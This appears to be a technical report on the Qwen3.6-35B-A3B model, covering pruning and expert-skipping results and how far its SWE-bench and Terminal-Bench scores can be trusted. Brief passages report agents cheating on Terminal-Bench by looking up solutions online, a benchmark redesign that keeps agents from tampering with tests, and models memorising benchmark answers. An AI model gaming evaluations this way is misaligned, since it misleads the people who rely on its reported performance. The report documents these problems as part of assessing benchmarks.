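Xu, Gao and colleagues compared UC-RAMP with six other methods on ten tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the methods with 25% and 50% removed. UC-RAMP and CAMERA remove neurons, while REAP removes whole experts. The first six tests are multiple-choice and cover everyday situations, school science or a passage of text.

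| Test | Unpruned | CAMERA 25% | CAMERA 50% | REAP 25% | REAP 50% | UC-RAMP 25% | UC-RAMP 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 94.3 | 95.2 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 78.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 94.1 | 94.8 | 88.8 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.9 | 95.5 | 89.9 | 94.2 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 88.9 |
| HellaSwag | 90.4 | 91.2 | 59.6 | 90.8 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 76.9 |
| WinoGrande | 91.3 | 92.8 | 81.9 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
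| RACE | 89.6 | 92.7 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 89.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 20.2 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 87.2 | 33.7 | 75.4 | 89.8 | 77.2 | 93.4 |
| MATH500 | 24.8 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 29.4 | 52.8 |
| HumanEval | 84.1 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 1.2 | 35.4 | 75.6 |
| Average | 76.9 | 69.9 | 56.1 | 69.4 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 74.2 |

After CAMERA removed a quarter of the neurons, the model did slightly better than the original on all six of the first tests but solved only 3 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. It still solved GSM8K's mathematics word problems, which take several steps, so it seems to have lost the ability to write code in particular. REAP had a similar effect at 50% removal. Models pruned with the other four methods scored between 62 and 77 on HumanEval at 25% removal, and between 11 and 30 at 50%.

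UC-RAMP had the best average with 50% of neurons removed, but some of its results are strange. It did better at 50% than at 25%. At 25%, its second stage, which swaps at most one neuron per expert, cut the HumanEval score from 72.6 to 35.4. At 50%, the pruned model scored more than twice as high as the unpruned model on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Deleting neurons is unlikely to have improved the model's mathematics that much, so the unpruned score needs an explanation.

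### Why the unpruned scores are so low

Alibaba reports 86.0 on GPQA for the unpruned model, compared with 20.2 here. Since GPQA questions have four options, guessing would give about 25. Many responses must therefore have contained no answer that the scoring software could read. Two other studies tested the same unpruned model:

| Study | Output limit (tokens) | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | HumanEval |
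|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Gao and colleagues | 2,048 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 84.1 |
| Xu, Zhao and colleagues | 2,048 | 47.5 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 16,384 (8,192 for HumanEval) | 57.1 | 97.4 | 96.3 |

The output limit alone can't explain the first row, because the second study used the same limit and the same version of the testing software. The two studies share a lead author, and their results for the older Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 are also close, with MATH500 scores of 80.6 and 80.0. That model has no thinking mode, while Qwen3.6 uses thinking by default. Neither paper specifies the mode, but the most likely explanation is that the first study left thinking on, so Qwen3.6 often reached the limit before giving an answer, and the second study turned it off. A problem with extracting answers from Qwen3.6's output could have had a similar effect.

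If so, GPQA and MATH500 in the pruning study partly measure how soon a model stops reasoning, and a pruned model can score higher on them just by reasoning more briefly. Without those two tests, UC-RAMP at 50% pruning averages 5.9 points below the unpruned model instead of 2.7, and its lead over the next-best method shrinks from 6.1 points to 3.1.

The collapse on HumanEval is more credible because Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4-26B-A4B also scored zero on it when pruned with CAMERA at 25%. Both models scored above 95 before pruning.

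### Channel pruning with longer outputs

Zhou and colleagues allowed longer responses, leaving thinking on for the tests that require written answers and setting a limit of 81,920 tokens on the AIME mathematics competition. Their method, RAMPr, keeps the neurons with the highest importance scores. The version in the table sums these scores across eleven kinds of calibration text.

| Test | Unpruned | 10% removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
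|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.5 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 75.1 |
| CMMLU (general knowledge in Chinese) | 85.2 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 76.2 |
| HellaSwag | 83.5 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 76.3 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 76.4 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| MATH500 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 85.4 |
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 87.2 |
| MBPP (Python problems) | 91.8 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 79.4 |
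| GPQA-Diamond | 57.1 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 25.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 53.3 |

With a quarter of the neurons removed, most scores stayed within three points of the original. The loss was larger on AIME, where the model solved 52 of the 60 problems instead of 57. With half the neurons removed, it solved only 34, although its GSM8K score barely changed. Testing a pruned model only on easy problems can therefore miss damage to long, difficult reasoning. The GPQA results are less reliable because the unpruned model's score is again far below Alibaba's, perhaps because the 16,384-token limit was too low.

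Removing half the neurons reduced memory use by 36%, less than expected from the parameter count, because the software padded each expert's width to a multiple of 128. The pruned model processed prompts 18% faster in batches of 32, but generated text about 6% more slowly.

### Skipping some of the eight experts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues compared ACE with other skipping methods, including one that uses only the routing weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each method skipped 10% or 20% of the chosen experts.

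| Test | No skipping | Routing weights only, 10% | ACE, 10% | Routing weights only, 20% | ACE, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| PIQA | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 47.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| MATH500 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| HumanEval | 95.1 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 93.9 | 95.7 |
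| LiveCodeBench | 57.4 | 59.7 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| Average | 81.2 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

Two established methods, NAEE and MoDES, caused no clear loss when skipping 10% or 20% of the chosen experts, with average scores between 80.6 and 81.3. A third, DiEP, did worse, averaging 79.2 at 10% and 76.9 at 20%. Skipping 20% of the chosen experts reduces the active parameters by only about 7%.

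When more experts were skipped, scores fell much further on some tests than on others, as they did with pruning. With 60% skipped using ACE, the model still scored 94.0 on ARC-Challenge, but its LiveCodeBench score fell to 27.2. When only the routing weights were used to decide which experts to skip, it scored 89.7 on ARC-Challenge and 29.3 on HumanEval.

Some numbers in this paper must be wrong. It describes every result as a single run but reports a HumanEval score of 91.22% for ACE at 50% skipping. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the nearest scores a single run could produce are 90.85% and 91.46%. NAEE's scores for Qwen3.6 at 50% and 60% skipping are also identical to those for Qwen3-30B-A3B on three tests, including HumanEval, which is very unlikely for two different models. The broad pattern is plausible, but small differences between the methods mean little.

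A simpler option is to use fewer experts for every token, for example six instead of eight. In *Don't Skip the Baseline*, Steimle, Elsken and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4-26B-A4B. More elaborate methods beat it by at most about 2.6 points, and only after the model had lost at least half its ability. They did not test ACE, and the ACE paper doesn't compare ACE with a fixed lower number of experts on Qwen3.6.

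### Why the calibration text matters

Two studies used REAP to remove half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and got very different results on similar programming problems. Jha's version solved 89.6% of HumanEval+, while the one tested by Xu, Gao and colleagues solved 1.2% of HumanEval. The second team used REAP's own calibration settings rather than Jha's coding-heavy mixture. Different test settings may also have contributed, but they are very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

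A more controlled comparison comes from Zhou and colleagues, who also tested an older method called Fisher pruning. It removes half the neurons in every expert, keeping those whose weights most affect the prediction loss on the calibration text. They made several versions of Qwen3.6 with it, each calibrated on different text. The table compares two of them:

| Version | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
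|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 96.7 | 96.3 | 91.8 |
| Fisher, calibrated on mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.3 | 15.2 | 21.2 |
| Fisher, calibrated on code (MBPP) | 63.8 | 65.9 | 61.0 |

Each version did better on the kind of task it was calibrated for. RAMPr, which used eleven kinds of text, did better than both on all three tests, though it also chooses neurons differently.

Another experiment by the same team helps explain why. They removed the 10% of neurons that scored highest for code, and the model's HumanEval score fell from 96.3 to zero. When they removed neurons at random, the score was still 95.7 after a 10% cut and close to 88 after a 25% cut. Most neurons are therefore expendable for any one task, but a small set is essential, and that set differs between tasks. If the calibration text contains no code, a pruning method can easily remove the neurons used for code.

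Calibrating on broader text weakens some of a pruned model's abilities, because the kept neurons must serve more tasks. When Zhou and colleagues halved Qwen3-30B-A3B using only text from tasks with written answers, it scored 63.4 on HumanEval, compared with 0.6 with the broader mixture. But it kept 80% of its original multiple-choice performance instead of 91%.

Calibration text can also make an expert seem to have more unused neurons than it does. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined one expert in the first layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. About 55% of its neuron values were close to zero. With only the largest 5% of values kept, 284 of the 512 neurons were never active. But the measurement used only Wikipedia text, so some of those neurons may be important for code or other languages.

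### How much can go

Removing about a quarter of the routed experts' parameters causes little loss on short coding, mathematics and knowledge tasks, provided that the calibration text covers those tasks. Removing half is reasonable only for a narrow purpose such as writing short Python functions, and even then the model loses some accuracy. The better removal method also depends on the model. REAP was the better choice for Qwen3.6 in Jha's tests, but on Gemma 4-26B-A4B it scored 12.8 points lower than a method that ranks experts by their total routing weight.

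None of these studies ran a pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a coding agent on a real software project. Jha's second attempt after a failed test comes closest but involves only one short program. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) shows that a fuller test is practical, since it ran a pruned model as an agent on the 731 software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Its pruned models include the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

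The AIME results are a reason for caution, since AIME is the only one of the Qwen3.6 tests that allows very long outputs, and the losses on it are larger than on most of the short tests. An agent also has to read unfamiliar code, follow instructions and call tools correctly, and each of these may depend on neurons that a calibration set of short programs would miss.

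## How the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench scores were obtained

Working as an agent, the model completed 73.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 51.5% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In both tests, a program called a harness (or scaffold) gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes, and sends back the results. The scores therefore depend on the harness and its limits as well as on the model.

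### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and uses real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Each bug had been reported in a GitHub issue and fixed by a developer. Some of the tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI released a human-checked subset, announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each, and kept 500.

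The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and it can change the code in any way. When it finishes, the benchmark runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second group passes on the original code and is run again to check that the repair broke nothing else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

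One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. An agent could solve it like this:

1. It searches the project for "UsernameValidator" and finds a file with two checks, one for plain English letters and one for international characters.
2. It reads the pattern that both checks use, `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The fault is in the final `$`, which in Python matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break.
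3. It replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in both checks.
4. It runs a short script to confirm that Django still accepts "alice" but now rejects "alice" followed by a line break.
5. It stops, and the benchmark runs the hidden tests.

Django's developers changed the same two lines. An agent that corrected only one of them would probably fail a hidden test and get no credit for the task.

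### The settings behind 73.4

Alibaba Cloud used an internal harness that gave the model a command-line shell, file-editing tools and a 200,000-token context. At a temperature of 1.0, the software picked each token at random according to the model's own probabilities, and a top-p setting of 0.95 excluded the least likely tokens. Because of this randomness, the model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

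A score of 73.4% is 367 of the 500 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of similar repairs, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.734 × 0.266 / 500) = 0.020

or 2.0 percentage points. The model's success rate on such repairs in general would then probably be between about 69.5% and 77.3%.

Alibaba doesn't say how many times it ran this test, but the scores probably come from single runs. Each task is worth 0.2 points, so a single run always gives a score with an even last digit. The scores of all five models in Alibaba's table end in an even digit, whereas averages over several runs would often end in an odd one. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly because the harness is internal.

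### A score that changed between tables

Alibaba reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 72.4 (362 solved tasks) for Qwen3.5-27B in February 2026, and 75.0 (375 tasks) for the same model in the April table that introduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The choice of tasks can't explain the change, because both scores cover the same 500 tasks. Chance might explain some of it. Suppose the model had an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks and always got the same result on the other 400. The score would then vary by about 1 point from run to run, and two runs would differ by 2.6 points or more only about 7% of the time. A change in the harness or its settings is at least as plausible. Alibaba warns in its footnotes that its AIME 2026 scores may differ from earlier ones because it now used the whole competition, but it gives no such explanation for SWE-bench.

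The change is large enough to reverse a ranking. In the April table, Qwen3.5-27B is 1.6 points ahead of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but with its February score it would be 1.0 point behind. Differences of one or two points between models in such a table therefore mean very little.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, covers a wider range of work than SWE-bench. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) announced the release of the second version together with Harbor, the software that runs it. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs.

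Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists 89 tasks, of which 26 are software engineering. Others involve system administration, security, data science and scientific computing, and one involves video processing. The benchmark's creators rated 4 tasks as easy, 55 as medium and 30 as hard. In an example from Vals AI, the agent must train a fastText model, a small program that classifies text. The tests examine only the final state of the container, so any method that produces the right result passes.

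Alibaba ran the Terminal-Bench tasks in Terminus-2, a harness made by the benchmark's team. The temperature was again 1.0, with a context of 256,000 tokens and a maximum output of 80,000 tokens. Alibaba set a time limit of three hours and provided 32 processors and 48 GB of memory.

The score of 51.5 is an average over five runs, or 445 attempts in all. It corresponds to 229 successes, or about 46 of the 89 tasks per run. Its sampling error depends on how much the model's results vary between attempts at the same task:

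- If the five attempts always had the same result, they would give no more information than one. The standard error would be √(0.515 × 0.485 / 89), or 5.3 points.
- If they were as independent as attempts at different tasks, the standard error would be √(0.515 × 0.485 / 445), or 2.4 points.

The true figure is between the two, so the Terminal-Bench score is probably less precise than the SWE-bench score, even though Alibaba repeated the test.

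### How time and computing resources affect the score

Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task, which was five minutes for most tasks in the first version. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) says that entrants may not change these limits, and compares a longer limit to extra time in an exam. OpenBlock Labs had allowed its agent 30 minutes per task, which lengthened the limit for 75 of the 80 tasks. The organisers removed its score. OpenBlock Labs then submitted new results with the correct limits, and its agent returned to first place.

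Alibaba's three-hour limit is six times the one that led to that removal. Alibaba broke no rule, because its score is not a leaderboard entry, but the score is not directly comparable with those obtained under the standard limits.

Extra time helps a model that reasons at length. At 50 tokens per second, a model can write 15,000 tokens in five minutes and 540,000 in three hours. A single output of 80,000 tokens, the maximum that Alibaba allowed, would take about 27 minutes.

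More time also lets an agent recover from a poor first attempt. In the fastText task, an agent with three hours can train several models, compare their accuracy and keep the best, while one with little time may have to submit the first model it trains. More processors can shorten each training run, and more memory prevents the system from stopping a run that would briefly exceed a lower limit.

ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises a test in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six configurations to measure the effect of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 points between the smallest and largest configurations. Extra capacity, up to three times the specified resources, mainly prevented failures unrelated to the agent's ability. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

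Generous limits can also make a test fairer. When the Terminal-Bench (2026) team revised version 2.0, it found eight tasks in which at least one valid approach could not reliably finish with the time, processors or memory provided. For version 4.0, it gave every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely run out of time. Alibaba's settings may therefore measure the model's ability more accurately than the original limits would, but they are less informative about its performance on an ordinary computer or under time pressure.

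### How much the harness matters

The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* lists four Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for OpenAI's GPT-5: 33.9 in Mini-SWE-Agent, 35.2 in Terminus 2, 41.5 in OpenHands and 49.6 in Codex CLI.

Codex CLI is OpenAI's harness, so OpenAI's models may do especially well in it. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the newer GPT-5.5 also scored higher in Codex CLI, but by only 5.2 points (83.4 to 78.2). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored lower in Google's own harness (66.3) than in Terminus 2 (74.4).

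Alibaba ran Terminal-Bench with Terminus-2, a public harness that doesn't consistently favour or penalise models. Outsiders can therefore check the Terminal-Bench score more easily than the SWE-bench score.

### An independent score of 24.6

An outside developer, itayinbarr (2026), obtained less than half of Alibaba's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The result, 24.6 ± 3.2, is in 120th place on the benchmark's leaderboard. The developer ran each of the 89 tasks five times on a laptop, using *little-coder*, a harness designed for small models on home computers.

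Snorkel AI describes the leaderboard's margins as 95% confidence intervals. This one is even narrower than the ±4.0 that 445 independent attempts would give, so it seems to measure only how much the score would vary if somebody repeated the same 89 tasks. Neither calculation comes close to explaining a gap of 27 points. The two tests differed in almost every other respect:

| | Alibaba | itayinbarr |
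|---|---|---|
| Harness | Terminus-2 | little-coder |
| Weights | precision not stated | 4-bit, according to the setup instructions |
| Context | 256,000 tokens | 16,384 tokens, according to the setup instructions |
| Steps per task | no limit stated | 40 |
| Reasoning | up to 80,000 tokens of output | limited in each step |
| Time | 3 hours | leaderboard limits |
| Memory for the task | 48 GB | less than 32 GB |

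The last figure follows from the laptop's 32 GB of ordinary memory, which also had to hold most of the model's 22 GB of weights.

The limits on steps, context and reasoning could all hurt performance on long tasks. An agent that needs 60 commands to build a program can't finish in 40 steps. With a context of 16,384 tokens, a few long error messages can push out earlier results. itayinbarr's *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent* describes an older version of the harness, which stopped the model after 2,048 tokens of reasoning and made it continue without thinking. Alibaba recommends allowing far more output than that. The current version has the same mechanism, though its limit for this run may have been different.

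The time limits are also harder to meet on a slow computer. In the tests described earlier, models of this kind wrote roughly 40 tokens per second on machines that kept experts in ordinary memory, as this laptop did. An agent running at that speed gets far less done before the deadline than one on a server.

Four-bit quantization is a less likely cause, since it made little difference in the available tests. Little-coder can also help small models. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, Qwen3.5-9B scored 45.6% with the older version of little-coder and 19.1% with the Aider harness. But those exercises are short, and restrictions that keep a small model on track there may stop it too early on Terminal-Bench. The developer lists the reasoning limit and the handling of stuck command-line sessions among the things to improve for longer tasks.

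The prompt is another possible cause. The project's results table lists the run under version 0.1.13, but according to another passage, the run used a prompt introduced in version 0.1.24. The newer prompt restored tool descriptions, which had helped on a task where results had got worse. If the run used the older prompt, the model may have lacked useful instructions.

Nobody seems to have changed these settings one at a time for this model. The 16-point range between harnesses for GPT-5 and the 6-point difference from computing resources come from other models and can't simply be added, and even their sum of 22 points is less than the gap. But they show that Alibaba's score could be right despite a gap of this size. Even so, people who run the model on a laptop can't expect it to complete half of such tasks.

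The developer has postponed a test on SWE-bench Verified until after further work on the harness.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, about seven weeks before Alibaba released the model, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct solutions, and models have been trained on some of the answers.

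OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests require details of the implementation that the issue doesn't mention. One issue asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with any other function name fails.
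- In 26 tasks, the tests check for extra functions. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single fault, but the original developer fixed three at once and the tests cover all three.
- The other 7 tasks have various other faults.

These 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the remaining 418 could be anywhere from 68%, if it solved all the flawed tasks, to 88%, if it solved none. The higher end is more likely if the model failed most of the tasks that were difficult for o3. OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks, so some of them may also be flawed.

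### Answers in the training data

The tasks and their solutions come from public projects. To find out whether models had memorised them, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Given only the identifier of the Django username task above, Gemini produced the new pattern and the correct line numbers.

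Memorised details can help a model pass a flawed test. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

OpenAI's study predates Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Alibaba hasn't disclosed the model's training data. The data probably includes some of these projects, since they are popular and public, but that doesn't show how much memorization contributed to the score of 73.4. The model's lower scores of 67.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 49.5 on SWE-bench Pro don't show this either, because those tests contain different and often harder tasks.

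### Replies to OpenAI

The Decoder noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to abandon the benchmark. Contamination can make rival models look better, especially open ones, and OpenAI was competing with them for small leads. Such a motive wouldn't affect the evidence, since anyone can inspect the `get_annotation` test. OpenAI also found contamination in its own model.

A more serious problem is that SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, also appears to be flawed. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Other organisations were adopting it too, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center switched its public dashboard to it. But OpenAI later audited the benchmark. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while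 a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Alibaba corrected some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and ran all the models in its table on the corrected version. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score of 49.5 is therefore comparable with the others in that table, but not necessarily with scores published elsewhere.

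### Faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a similar share of faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Some relied on online resources that had changed since the benchmark's release, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One task required a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests were written for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

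Version 2.1, which fixes these tasks, appeared on May 6, 2026, three weeks after Alibaba's results. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the agents' ranking hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958). The faults therefore matter more for the absolute score of 51.5 than for comparisons between models.

The correction might not raise Alibaba's score by much. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists seven models tested on both versions in Terminus 2, and their scores changed by −0.9 to +7.7 points. Alibaba's generous time and memory limits had probably already removed some of the obstacles that version 2.1 addressed.

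Agents can also cheat on Terminal-Bench because its tasks allow internet access. The benchmark's team found that some agents had looked up solutions online. It now gives such attempts a score of zero and requires a full record of every successful attempt on the 2.0 leaderboard. Alibaba doesn't mention a similar check in its footnotes.

### The tests that have taken over

By the middle of 2026, the best models solved most of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and their scores were too close to distinguish them well. The Terminal-Bench team therefore released version 3.0 with 74 new, harder tasks. Agents can see how long they have in this version, and the tests run in a separate container so that agents can't tamper with them. Version 4.0 introduced the eight-hour limit, corrected 19 tasks and removed 8. Terminal-Bench's official instructions now use version 4.1.

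Snorkel AI lists these leading results, including two newer software engineering tests:

| Test | Leading model or agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | NexAU-AHE with GPT-5.5 | 84.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 87.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 42.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Copilot Fusion | 71.2 |
| Senior SWE-bench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.3 |
| SWE-bench CLI | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.6 |

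Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench aren't comparable. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9 on version 2.1 and 21.1 on version 3.0. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would probably also score far below 51.5 on version 3.0, which the Terminal-Bench team designed to challenge much stronger models.

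## Comparison with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and later models of the same size

Alibaba's benchmark tables also include Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which came out two months before Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The two models have the same design, so the difference in their scores can't come from the sparse layers.

Both models have 40 layers, with the same widths, expert configuration, vocabulary size and number of attention heads. HackerNoon's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* lists a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and ApX, a directory of models, lists 16 attention heads and 2 key-value heads for Qwen3.5. Unsloth's copy of the Qwen3.6 model card has the same numbers. Any difference in the models' scores must therefore come from training, chance or the way Alibaba ran the tests.

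### What Alibaba has disclosed about the training

Alibaba Cloud's release post describes Qwen3.6's results but not its training method, data or base model. The model card adds only that the model went through pre-training and post-training, and was further trained to use its reasoning from earlier turns. HackerNoon describes Qwen3.5's reinforcement learning as "scaled across million-agent environments". Qwen3.6 may have had more training of this kind, but Alibaba hasn't said so.

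Alibaba also hasn't said whether Qwen3.6 started from the same base model as Qwen3.5. The two models score almost the same on knowledge tests, which would fit a shared base, since a model learns most of its facts in pre-training. Zhou and colleagues found that both models divide subjects among their experts to almost the same degree, which would fit a shared base too. But two models trained separately on similar data could also be alike in these ways.

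Comparing the two models' weights, which are both public, would show more clearly whether the models share a common ancestor. Which expert gets which number depends on the random values at the start of training, so expert 17 in a given layer of one model would closely resemble expert 17 in the same layer of the other only if they do.

### How the scores changed

The table shows a selection of the results that Alibaba published in April 2026.

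| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair Python projects | 70.0 | 73.4 | +3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Repair projects in other languages | 60.3 | 67.2 | +6.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make harder changes to projects | 44.6 | 49.5 | +4.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete command-line tasks | 40.5 | 51.5 | +11.0 |
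| SkillsBench | Do specialised tasks with written guides | 4.4 | 28.7 | +24.3 |
| NL2Repo | Build a whole project from a description | 20.5 | 29.4 | +8.9 |
| MCPMark | Operate outside software through tools | 27.0 | 37.0 | +10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve programming problems | 74.6 | 80.4 | +5.8 |
| GPQA | Answer difficult science questions | 84.2 | 86.0 | +1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer broad knowledge questions | 85.3 | 85.2 | −0.1 |
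| MMLU-Redux | Answer broad knowledge questions | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| C-Eval | Answer knowledge questions in Chinese | 90.2 | 90.0 | −0.2 |
| HLE | Answer very hard expert questions | 22.4 | 21.4 | −1.0 |
| TAU3-Bench | Serve customers with the help of tools | 68.9 | 67.2 | −1.7 |
| Tool Decathlon | Carry out long tasks in many applications | 28.7 | 26.9 | −1.8 |

The gains are largest in agentic coding, where nine of Alibaba's ten scores rose. The tenth, which fell from 51.0 to 50.0, measures how often the model succeeds in all three attempts at a task on Claw-Eval, a test of general-purpose agents. The average Claw-Eval score rose from 65.4 to 68.7.

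On QwenWebBench, Alibaba's internal test of web pages, games and animations, a judge model rates the results on an Elo scale, as in chess. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 1,397, up from 978 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On the usual scale, a 419-point lead means the judge would choose the newer model's work about 92% of the time.

Scores on image and video tests changed much less. The two models differ by less than 2 points on 19 of the 22 tests. The largest gain was on ODInW13, a test of locating objects in varied images, where the score rose from 42.6 to 50.8.

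### Which changes exceed noise

The gain on SWE-bench Verified may be due to chance. The newer model solved 17 more tasks than the older one, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. If there were 101 such tasks, the newer model solved 59 and the older one 42, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. If there were only 41, the split was 29 to 12, and the chance falls to about 1%. Alibaba hasn't published results for individual tasks, so the actual number is unknown. The larger gains on the other two SWE-bench tests make a real improvement more likely.

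Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed about 10 more of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks per run than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a gain of 11 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is between 3.3 and 7.4 points, depending on how much the results varied between attempts at the same task. Both models were tested on the same tasks, which reduces the error further, so the gain is probably not due to chance alone.

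A greater concern is that Alibaba may not have tested both models under the same conditions. ApX lists 69.2 for the older model on SWE-bench Verified, presumably its original score from February. Alibaba's April table gives a different score, so Alibaba seems to have rerun that test. But ApX's Terminal-Bench score of 40.5 matches the one in the April table. Five new runs would probably have given a slightly different average, so Alibaba may have reused the old result. If it changed the time limit or other settings in between, part of the 11-point gap comes from that change.

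The gain on GPQA amounts to fewer than four questions if Alibaba used the usual 198-question set, and could easily be chance. The declines on HLE, TAU3-Bench and Tool Decathlon are also too small to show that the model got worse. All three are smaller than the 2.6-point change in Alibaba's SWE-bench Verified score for Qwen3.5-27B between February and April, when that model itself did not change.

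### Skill or reliable tool calls?

Qwen3.6's gain over Qwen3.5 on SkillsBench is far too large to be due to chance. Alibaba ran 78 tasks five times each in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. Qwen3.5 succeeded in about 17 of 390 attempts and Qwen3.6 in about 112, though this doesn't mean that Qwen3.6 is six times as skilled.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on SkillsBench is strangely low. The dense Qwen3.5-27B scored 27.2 on the same test, but the gap between the two models was much smaller on other agent tests. The dense model led by 41.6 to 40.5 on Terminal-Bench, 36.3 to 27.0 on MCPMark and 41.8 to 29.1 on VITA-Bench, while the 35B model was slightly ahead on the Claw-Eval average. Gemma 4-26B-A4B, a sparse model from Google, solved 17.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet it scored higher on SkillsBench, at 12.3.

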